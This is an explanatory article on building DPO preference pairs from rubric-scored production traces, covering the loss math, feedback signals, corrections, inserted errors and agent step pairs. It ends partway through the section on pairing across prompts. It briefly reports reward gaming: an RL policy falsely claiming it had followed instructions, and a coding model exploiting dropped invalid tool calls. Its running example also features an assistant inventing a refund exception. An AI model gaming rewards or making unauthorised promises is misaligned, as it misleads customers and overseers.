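# Building preference datasets from rubric-scored production traces: pairing, noise and failure clusters

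## What is a preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers train on such datasets to make a model's answers more accurate, safer or better suited to some purpose, usually after the model has learned to follow instructions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines an entry as a triplet of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Such an entry is called a preference pair.

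In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers train a separate reward model on their judgments. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues considered this process complex and often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), they proposed a method (DPO) that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers have since widely adopted DPO for production-scale models, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026).

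The labels can come from a language model instead of people. A team that runs a product on a language model usually keeps a log of production traces, each of which records one real use: the input, any documents the system retrieved, its calls to other software, the output and any user feedback. The team can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, often with weights. A second language model, the judge, then scores the logged outputs against the rubric, and the team pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones.

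### A refund request after 40 days

Suppose that a shop runs a support assistant, and its log contains this invented trace:

| Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | A customer bought headphones 40 days ago, does not like them and asks for a refund |
| Retrieved material | The shop's refund policy: refunds within 30 days of purchase, store credit within 60 |
| Tool call | An order lookup, which confirms the purchase date |
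| Output | A warm message: the 30-day limit has passed, but first-time buyers get an exception, so the refund is on its way |
| User feedback | Thumbs up |

The refund policy contains no exception for first-time buyers. The assistant made it up, and the thumbs-up shows only that the promise pleased the customer. To get a second answer, the team runs the same prompt through the model again. This time the assistant replies, rather curtly, that refunds end after 30 days and that store credit is still available. The judge marks both answers against four criteria, with 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it fails:

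| Criterion | Weight | Logged answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only what the refund policy allows | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Compares the purchase date with the 30-day limit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a remedy that is open to the customer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a friendly tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule as

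$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ the judge's mark of 0 or 1. The second answer becomes the chosen side and the logged answer the rejected side. The score gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, is 0.6.

The training file contains much less than the two tables. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, shows a record with prompt, chosen and rejected fields. The prompt field has to include the refund policy and the order record as well as the customer's message, or the model would learn to state a 30-day limit that isn't in its input. OpenAI's *direct preference optimization* guide requires the two answers to be alternatives for the last assistant message in the conversation, so a mistake three messages earlier needs a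 separate record that ends at that message.

### From the log to a trained model

The whole process has seven steps.

1. The system logs each use as a trace.
2. The judge scores each output against the rubric.
3. The team groups the traces, for example by prompt class (prompts that ask for the same kind of thing, such as late refunds) or by the way in which the assistant failed.
4. It pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
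5. It filters the pairs, and drops those with a small score gap or a garbled answer.
6. It trains the model on the pairs that remain.
7. It checks the new model on requests that it held back from training.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for a model that answers questions about images. Each question had its own rubric of essential and additional criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The judge gave each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. It scored every answer three times, and the researchers took the median. A chosen answer needed full marks on every essential criterion, with half marks allowed on one. A rejected answer had to get 0 on an essential criterion or half marks on two. The researchers also required a minimum score gap, kept the four pairs with the widest gaps for each question, and used no answer more than twice.

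The model's average on three sets of image questions rose modestly, from 81.14 to 82.69. When the researchers instead chose the pairs by the outcome of each answer, the average fell to 75.82, which shows that badly chosen pairs can leave a model worse than it was before training. All the answers were on-policy, meaning that the researchers sampled them from the model they were about to train. A production log often holds answers from an earlier model, and the experiment did not test that case.

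### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from a label, a training method needs some assumption about where labels come from. DPO takes its assumption from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the better answer usually wins the comparison, though not always. With $y_w$ for the winner (the chosen answer) and $y_l$ for the loser (the rejected one), the probability of the observed label is

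$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

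RLHF estimates $r$ from the pairs and then trains the model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. Two models figure in this. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$ (the term has no connection with the shop's refund policy). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. A number $\beta>0$ sets the penalty for straying. This problem has an exact solution:

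$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ keeps the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with a high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

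The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term is the same for both and drops out of the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. (For answers to two different prompts it would not drop out.) What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply, and with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ it gives the DPO loss for one pair:

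$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity $\rho(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, which is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give that answer and negative if it is less likely. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta$ gives the answer's implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. The difference $\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)$ is the margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

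Take the refund pair with $\beta=0.1$. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. Suppose that partway through training, the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is now about seven times as likely as the reference model to give the honest reply, and about a twentieth as likely to invent the exception. The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.47$. With $\beta=0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, leaving little to gain from further change. This is why a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The AI company Thinking Machines suggests starting with 0.1 in its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide.

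The gradient shows what a single training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the terms in square brackets push the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at the margin of 0.5 in the example, and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The pairs that the policy gets most wrong therefore get the strongest push, which is useful if the labels are right. If a judge's error has put the worse answer on the chosen side,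 the push in the wrong direction gets stronger as the policy gets better at telling the two answers apart.

The loss also doesn't ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, but in the first case the policy has become less likely to give the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues call this likelihood collapse and report that it happens in practice. In the refund case, the assistant could stop inventing exceptions without becoming any more likely to give the right reply, with the probability moving to answers that nobody has scored. One remedy is to add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, as Yu and colleagues did in their training. Hugging Face's library logs the average implicit reward for each side as well as the margin, so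 the problem is easy to watch for. The rewards would be 0.2 and −0.3 in the healthy case, and −0.1 and −0.6 in the collapsed one.

### What the label leaves out

A pair records which answer is better but not why. Xie and colleagues point out that you can work out the preference from the marks for each criterion, but not the reverse. In the refund pair, the rejected answer is the friendlier one. The judge objected to its promise and liked its tone, but the pair doesn't record this, so DPO pushes the policy away from both. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). If the two answers open with the same words, those tokens cancel in the gradient. Every token from the first difference onwards counts, whether or not it affected the score. Only other pairs, in which the friendlier answer wins or the tone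 is equal, can correct what the policy learns about tone.

The pair also doesn't record how much better one answer is. The score gap of 0.6 appears nowhere in the loss, and the margin of 0.5 comes from the models' probabilities, not from the judge. A pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 would produce the same kind of record and have the same loss at the start of training. According to *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025), hard labels discard "partial preference strength or equivalence between responses". *MixDPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to using a single fixed $\beta$, which treats all the labels as equally confident.

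Much of the work since 2023 tries to restore information about how strongly one answer is preferred over another. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods, including ODPO, which requires a larger margin when the gap between the answers is larger, and Curri-DPO, which trains on the widest gaps first. A team with rubric scores already has the numbers these methods use. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists successors that change DPO in other ways: IPO, which counters DPO's tendency to overfit labels that never vary; KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad mark for each answer; SimPO, which removes the reference model; and ORPO, which combines preference training with ordinary training on example answers. KTO is the most interesting of these for production logs because it does not need pairs.

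None of them has clearly replaced DPO. When Liu and colleagues compared nine methods on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, ORPO had the best average on one base model and an older method, SLiC-HF, had the best on another. On two models already trained to follow instructions, DPO slightly lowered the average, from 34.9 to 34.2 and from 38.6 to 38.2, and hardly any of the other methods improved on the original model. These tests measure general ability, though, and a shop that wants honest answers about refunds has a narrower goal.

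The same rubric scores could instead serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The policy generates new answers during training, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The size of each score then affects training, but the judge has to run throughout. With DPO, a team can score a set of pairs once and read through it before training starts, but the model explores fewer new answers.

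Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model with both DPO and reinforcement learning, using four different rubric-based scorers. For DPO, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. Reinforcement learning did not beat DPO on the overall average with any of the scorers. The best DPO policy reached 57.9 and the best reinforcement learning policy 57.4, compared with 53.9 for the starting model. With one scorer, reinforcement learning lowered the average to 51.8, while DPO raised it to 55.5. The reinforcement learning policy trained with that scorer had learned to end some answers by claiming to have followed the instructions. It did so in 56 of its 541 answers on one test, compared with 1 for the starting model.

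Those pairs also came from fresh samples. Thinking Machines recommends DPO as simpler and cheaper than classical RLHF if the pairs resemble what the model itself would write. If they don't, it advises a light round of training on example answers, or new pairs from the current model. A shop that has changed its model since the headphones conversation would have to check that the trace still resembles what the new model would write before using it.

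## What do production logs contain, and where does the missing half of a pair come from?

The team in the headphones example ran the prompt a second time because its log held only one answer. Most logs do, because the assistant sends the customer only one reply. A log holds a second answer when a user presses a button for a new reply, a product shows two answers side by side, or a staff member edits the model's draft before sending it. Otherwise the team has to produce the second answer afterwards. It also has to decide which traces are worth the effort, and user feedback is a poor guide to that.

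### Who gives feedback, and about what

Most users never react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The reactions were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them as a friendly way to end a chat. A dataset built from these reactions would therefore contain many goodbyes and few refund requests.

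The researchers trained a model to predict this reaction, then used its predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. In a live test, the version that gave the reaction the most weight received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores dropped. Giving the reaction too much weight also led to replies that ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal, and filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped. The honest reply in the refund example is a justified refusal, so a team that selected answers by this kind of signal would tend to keep the reply with the invented exception.

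Written feedback, by contrast, is more often negative than positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Complaints, corrections and rephrased requests were common, especially late in a conversation, and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some kind of feedback. Praise could also be misleading, because many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get harmful material out of a model, and the user was encouraging the model to comply.

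Feedback of this kind is also hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini, with examples in its instructions, caught only 36% of the feedback messages that the researchers had labelled by hand. Training models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones with KTO, the method that needs no pairs, gave mixed results. One model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data. Training on new answers from GPT-4o-mini helped much more, but choosing the prompts that had drawn complaints didn't help. On WildBench, randomly chosen prompts did as well or slightly better in three of four comparisons and clearly better in the fourth. Complaints can help a team find problems, but these experiments give little reason to build the whole dataset from them.

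The age of the logged answers is also a problem. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, wrote most of the LMSYS answers, and 2023 versions of GPT wrote the WildChat ones. For random LMSYS prompts, a reward model scored GPT-4o-mini's new answer higher than the logged one 88% of the time. If a team pairs old answers with new ones, its labels will mostly reflect which model wrote the answer.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids this by using its data almost immediately. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on how users respond to it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. Jackson and colleagues expect older data would make training harder and more likely to overshoot. In live tests, the share of the model's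 edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Few support teams could work this fast or supply the billions of tokens each round uses.

According to the same report, Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Broken calls therefore never received a negative reward, and the model learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping such calls as negative examples. With DPO, the model can't exploit the gap this way because the pairs are fixed before training starts. But a team that discards malformed traces will still have no pairs that teach the model to avoid them.

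### Two answers side by side: Airbnb's pilot

Airbnb got the missing answer by asking its support staff to compare two replies while they worked. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 human support agents who served US customers through a messaging channel where a reply can take hours. For each case, the system proposed two replies in random order, sometimes from different models. The agent marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they would use it and why, rated the documents the system had retrieved, and named any that were missing. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000. Airbnb had previously collected labels separately from the live work, mostly in spreadsheets. With the pilot, the time needed for a model update fell from three months to weeks.

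A human expert and a language model then checked whether each label fitted what the agent had done. A label failed the check if, for example, the agent had preferred answer A but sent the customer answer B. Compared with the older labels, agreement rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for preferences, from 0.721 to 0.775 for decisions to use an answer, and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of documents. These figures show that the agents' labels were consistent with their actions, but not that the labels were right. Agreement on preferences was lower in a later comparison of about 2,000 cases, where human reviewers agreed with only 72% of the labels and the language model with about 62%.

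Airbnb used the pairs to train its answer-writing model with ORPO, mixing new and older labels in equal parts. On test cases from the pilot, helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713 and correctness from 0.851 to 0.882. Training on the older labels alone gave 0.691 and 0.868. People preferred the new system's answer in 60% of side-by-side comparisons and the old system's in 33%. The agents' use of suggested answers rose by 4.5%. Not all of the improvement is due to the preference pairs, because Airbnb had also used the pilot's labels to improve its document search.

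Many of the examples turned out to be dispensable. A language model filtered out answers that strayed from their instructions and labels that seemed to conflict with the agent's actions. This removed 34.5% of the examples for the answer-writing model. Training on what remained raised citation accuracy from 0.112 to 0.131, while helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. (Citation accuracy here is the number of documents that both the model and the human cite, divided by the number that either cites.)

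Zhao and colleagues also found that the agents' preferences weren't enough on their own:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Answers that agents marked as better or significantly better | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| The same, limited to answers that agents also adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Preferences alone gave the most helpful answers but made the citations worse. Adding the adoption filter lost about two thirds of the helpfulness gain but raised citation accuracy above the baseline. This may be because agents take more care over a reply that will go to a customer than over a comparison. For a team with a rubric, the result supports giving evidence its own criterion instead of relying on an overall impression.

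The pilot had a fixed group of agents who labelled cases as part of their job. If labelling became optional, the labelled cases would no longer resemble the traffic as a whole. Zhao and colleagues plan to correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being labelled. If agents labelled half of all cancellations but only a tenth of late refunds, each labelled cancellation would count twice and each labelled late refund ten times. The method can't account for kinds of cases that nobody labels.

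### Fresh samples and answers from other models

A team without dozens of annotators can sample a new answer from the current model and use the judge to score it against the logged one. If the current model also wrote the logged answer, both answers are on-policy. If the logged answer is old, it's safer to sample several new answers, pair the best with the worst, and use the log only for prompts.

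A new sample has to start from the same information as the old one, so a log that stores only the messages isn't enough. If the shop reran the headphones request two months later with live data, the order lookup would show a purchase 100 days ago, and even the offer of store credit would be wrong. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent at T-Tech and kept snapshots of customer data so that they could replay old conversations.

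Sampling also works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. If it succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one good answer in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q=0.3$, four samples give a 76% chance and eight give 94%. For $q=0.02$, eight samples give only 15%. Fresh sampling is therefore least likely to supply a chosen answer for the failures that most need correcting.

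The obvious remedy is to ask a stronger model, but this can backfire. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built pairs in several ways from the same prompts and used them to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the source of the answers made almost no difference. In safety training it made a large one. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer from two of the models, so lower is better:

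| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best, by a reward model's score | The model's own worst | 16% | 29% |
| The best from a pool of 11 models | The worst from the pool | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 56% | 66% |
| The answer that people chose in an existing dataset | The model's own answer | 64% | 68% |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones with hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned surface features that distinguish one writer from another, rather than what makes an answer safe. They couldn't identify those features. Working with the human-chosen answers, they evened out the lengths, removed stray formatting and matched the answers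 for relevance, but none of this helped much.

Labelling probably explains some of the gap. In the two worst rows, the outside answer was always the chosen one, and nobody checked whether it was better. In the pool of 11 models, a reward model picked both sides, and the results were much closer to those for the model's own answers. A team that scores every answer against a rubric is closer to the second case, but it faces the same risk if its rejected answers come from last year's model and its chosen ones from this year's. The classifier is an easy way to test for this. If it separates the two sides almost perfectly, the policy probably can too, without learning anything about refunds. Wang and colleagues got the safest results when the two sides were moderately easy to tell apart. Pairs that were very hard to separate also gave worse results, perhaps because their labels carried too little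 information.

Human-written answers caused similar trouble at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers. These had high perplexity, meaning the model assigned the wording a low probability, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose some of its other abilities. The team then added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) so that the model wrote the refusals itself. Training on pairs with these refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects.

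The shop could do the same by adding "the refund policy has no exceptions" to the system prompt and sampling a new reply. It should then leave that sentence out of the training record, or the model might learn to be honest only when the prompt includes it.

### Corrections

A correction is a rewritten version of the failed answer. In the refund example, it would keep the warm greeting and the correct remark about the 30-day limit, and replace the invented exception with an offer of store credit. Both answers in the pair would then be equally friendly, so training would no longer push the model away from a friendly tone.

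D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea under the name CLAIR. They took answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4-turbo improve each one with as few changes as possible. For comparison they built three other datasets of the same size, with 32,000 prompts each. They trained the model on each dataset for 18 rounds and tested it after every round on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the largest gain at any point in training with DPO, in percentage points:

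| Source of the pairs | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and GPT-4-turbo's correction of it (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| Two answers from the model, ranked by a judge | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 1.10 | 4.30 |
| The model's answer and a new answer from GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −3.10 |

With DPO, then, corrections did no better than fresh samples, and on one version of the test they did much worse. They only came out ahead with a different loss, called APO-zero:

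$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

APO-zero treats the two answers in a pair separately, raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. This guards against the likelihood collapse that DPO allows. Training on corrections with this loss gave gains of up to 7.65 and 5.95 points, the highest in the experiment, probably because a stronger model wrote the corrections. They were better than Llama's usual output but improbable for it, so training needed to make them more likely. APO-zero would be a poor choice when the chosen answers are worse than the model's usual output.

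In the last row of the table, GPT-4-turbo also wrote the chosen answers, but from scratch, and the model got worse. So CLAIR's benefit comes from keeping the changes small, not just from using a stronger writer. All these figures are the best of 18 test results, so they overstate typical performance. Averaged over the 18 rounds on the June version, corrections with DPO lowered the score by 1.68 points, while corrections with APO-zero raised it by 2.93. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public research dataset, whereas a support log has longer inputs and stricter factual requirements.

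Some products collect corrections without asking for them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) deals with writing and coding assistants, whose users often edit the model's text. The edited version can serve as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. In customer service, staff often take over when the assistant fails. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that passes unresolved conversations to human support, along with the assistant's attempted reply and the evidence behind it. The staff annotate that evidence as part of their work, and their own reply to the customer is a natural candidate for the chosen answer.

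A good human reply can be a bad training target. Stoianov and colleagues split 2,760 replies by T-Tech's human operators into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the agent's knowledge base and tool records. They could fully verify 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies contained no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. The operators may still have been right, since they could see information that the agent couldn't.

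Suppose an operator at the shop grants a refund after 40 days because an internal note shows the parcel arrived two weeks late. If the assistant can't see the note, the reply looks like an unexplained exception. Using that reply as the chosen answer would teach the assistant the same failure the team wants to remove.

Deleting the unsupported claims didn't solve the problem. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite each operator's reply using only what the evidence supported, then trained an agent on the rewritten replies as ordinary example answers. That agent met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent trained on filtered GPT-5.5 conversations. They then used the operators' verified claims as a checklist during reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for covering those claims and for stating only what its own evidence supported. In a live test with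 about 17,500 conversations on each side, the share of conversations that closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the new one. The test compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much the training contributed. A team that builds pairs could still use the checklist by adding the verified claims to the rubric that the judge applies to fresh samples.

### Inserting an error into a good answer

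If the logged answer is good, the pair still needs a bad one. A model that usually handles late refunds well may rarely produce a clear failure to use as the rejected answer. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) created such failures by telling the model to rewrite a good answer to include a particular kind of error: a factual or calculation mistake, a flaw in the logic, or a made-up claim. The shop could take an honest reply about the 30-day limit and have the model add an exception that isn't in the policy.

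Rao and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback. With KTO, the errors raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness from 64.3 to 70.2, while ordinary rejected answers from the same dataset raised it only to 65.7. With DPO, the average was 69.4 with the errors and 64.8 with the ordinary rejected answers. Most of the improvement was in truthfulness, where the score on one measure rose from 42.4 to 60.2. The truthfulness test measures the probability the model assigns to ready-made true and false answers, so it doesn't show directly that the model invents less when it writes freely. Llama3-8B also gained in truthfulness but fell from 68.5 to 62.9 on a reasoning test.

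The size of the error mattered. Rao and colleagues inserted errors at four levels of severity, without specifying their type, and compared the averages:

| Errors in the rejected answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3 |
| Minor | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 67.4 |
| Major | 68.5 |
| Critical (almost everything is wrong) | 64.4 |

The model learned almost nothing from answers that were wrong from beginning to end, presumably because it was already unlikely to write them. The type of error mattered less. The average was 69.9 for made-up claims alone, 69.1 for flawed logic, 68.3 for factual mistakes and 68.5 for major errors of no particular type.

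When a team inserts an error into a good reply, it knows exactly what is wrong with the rejected answer, but the error is only as realistic as the instructions. The team can make the instructions more realistic by basing them on failures in the logs. For example, the headphones trace contains the excuse that first-time buyers get an exception, and the team could insert similar excuses into good replies to other late-refund requests. It could also reuse a logged failure from a similar prompt unchanged, but that causes other problems.

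### Agents that act in several steps

So far each trace has contained one answer that was right or wrong. An agent works through a series of steps, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. Suppose that the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, and that a run goes like this:

1. The assistant looks up the order.
2. It retrieves the refund policy.
3. It issues the refund and gives "first-time buyer exception" as the reason.
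4. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

Only the third step is wrong. Even the final message is true, because the refund has gone through by then. If the team pairs this run with a successful one, DPO pushes down the probability of every step in it, including the three good ones. Identical opening words would cancel in the gradient, but two separate runs seldom share wording, even when they do the same things. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in mathematics, where a wrong solution may contain a long stretch of correct work. Pairing only the final messages doesn't help, because one follows a refund and the other doesn't. Their prompts therefore differ, and the term that depends on the prompt no longer cancels in the DPO formula.

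The solution is to give both halves the same history up to the first wrong step. Let $s_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$, $a^-$ the wrong action and $a^+$ a better one. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with $s_t$ as the prompt, $a^+$ as the chosen answer and $a^-$ as the rejected one. In the example, $s_3$ contains the customer's request, the order record and the policy. The rejected action is the refund, and the chosen one is a message that refuses the refund and offers store credit.

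The hard part is finding $a^+$. One way is to search the log for another run that reached the same point but continued differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for agents that operate web pages. An automatic checker passes or fails every step, and the team pairs a passing action with a failing one from another attempt that had reached the same page with the same goal. *EvoCUA* (2026), which studies computer-use agents, compares a failed run with a successful one, identifies the wrong steps and looks for a matching state in a window of nearby steps. It also builds pairs from the state just after the mistake, where the chosen response reflects on what went wrong and the rejected one continues blindly. For the shop's assistant, such a pair would teach it to report a mistaken refund as a mistake instead of cheerfully announcing it.

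Exact matches are rare in customer service because wording varies between conversations. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) creates the alternative instead. A stronger model proposes other actions at each step of a failed run, and a scoring model picks the steps where the original action was poor and an alternative was good. The policy then continues from each alternative to the end of the task, and the alternative becomes the chosen side only if the run succeeds. This check guards against the common error of blaming a step that looks bad but made no difference. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists a similar method, CausalFlow, which changes individual steps to find which one caused the failure.

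Even a small number of failed runs may be useful. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 37 failed runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems into corrective guidance. Average success over five attempts rose by 4.8 points, and the variance fell by 35%. However, the study didn't use the failures as preference pairs, and it measured the effect on a benchmark.

A production log records only what happened after the action the agent took, so it has no tool results for the alternatives. On a benchmark, researchers can return to step 3 and try another action as often as they like. T-Tech could replay its agent's old conversations because the agent's tools only read data, so a snapshot was enough. A tool that issues refunds changes the data, so a shop with such a tool would need a test copy of its order and payment systems to check whether a different third step would have ended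 well.

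## Can answers to different prompts be paired?

A log with one answer per prompt contains many good answers and some bad ones. Pairing them across prompts would avoid the need for new samples, but the two ways of doing it fail for different reasons. The team could file a good reply to one customer and a bad reply to another under the same prompt, although the model wrote one of them for a different request. Or it could leave each answer with its own prompt and compare only the scores.

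### Filing both answers under one prompt

Suppose a customer who bought a kettle 45 days ago received an honest refusal. The team completes the pair by using the headphones reply, with its invented exception, as the rejected answer to the kettle request. The pair fits the DPO formula because both answers share a prompt. But the rejected answer is about headphones, so the policy can lower the loss just by making replies about the wrong product less likely. This trains it to match replies to requests, which it could already do, and teaches it little about avoiding invented exceptions. If the team uses the borrowed reply as the chosen answer instead, training makes irrelevant replies more likely.

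An answer's score under one prompt doesn't apply to another either. A message that a refund is on its way may deserve 9 out of 10 when the purchase is 12 days old and 2 when it is 40 days old, so the judge has to score the answer again under its new prompt. The reused answer is also useful only if it could plausibly be a reply to that prompt. That usually means changing the product, the dates and the order number, which more or less amounts to writing a new answer with a known error in it.

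### Why DPO needs a shared prompt

If each answer keeps its own prompt, relevance is no longer a problem, but the DPO formula is. The reward behind DPO includes a term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. For an answer $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ and an answer $y_2$ to prompt $x_2$, the difference in reward is

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x_2)}+\beta\big(\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big).$$

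The last term is zero when both answers respond to the same prompt, and the remaining terms are the margin in the DPO loss. If the prompts differ, the last term remains, but the loss omits it.

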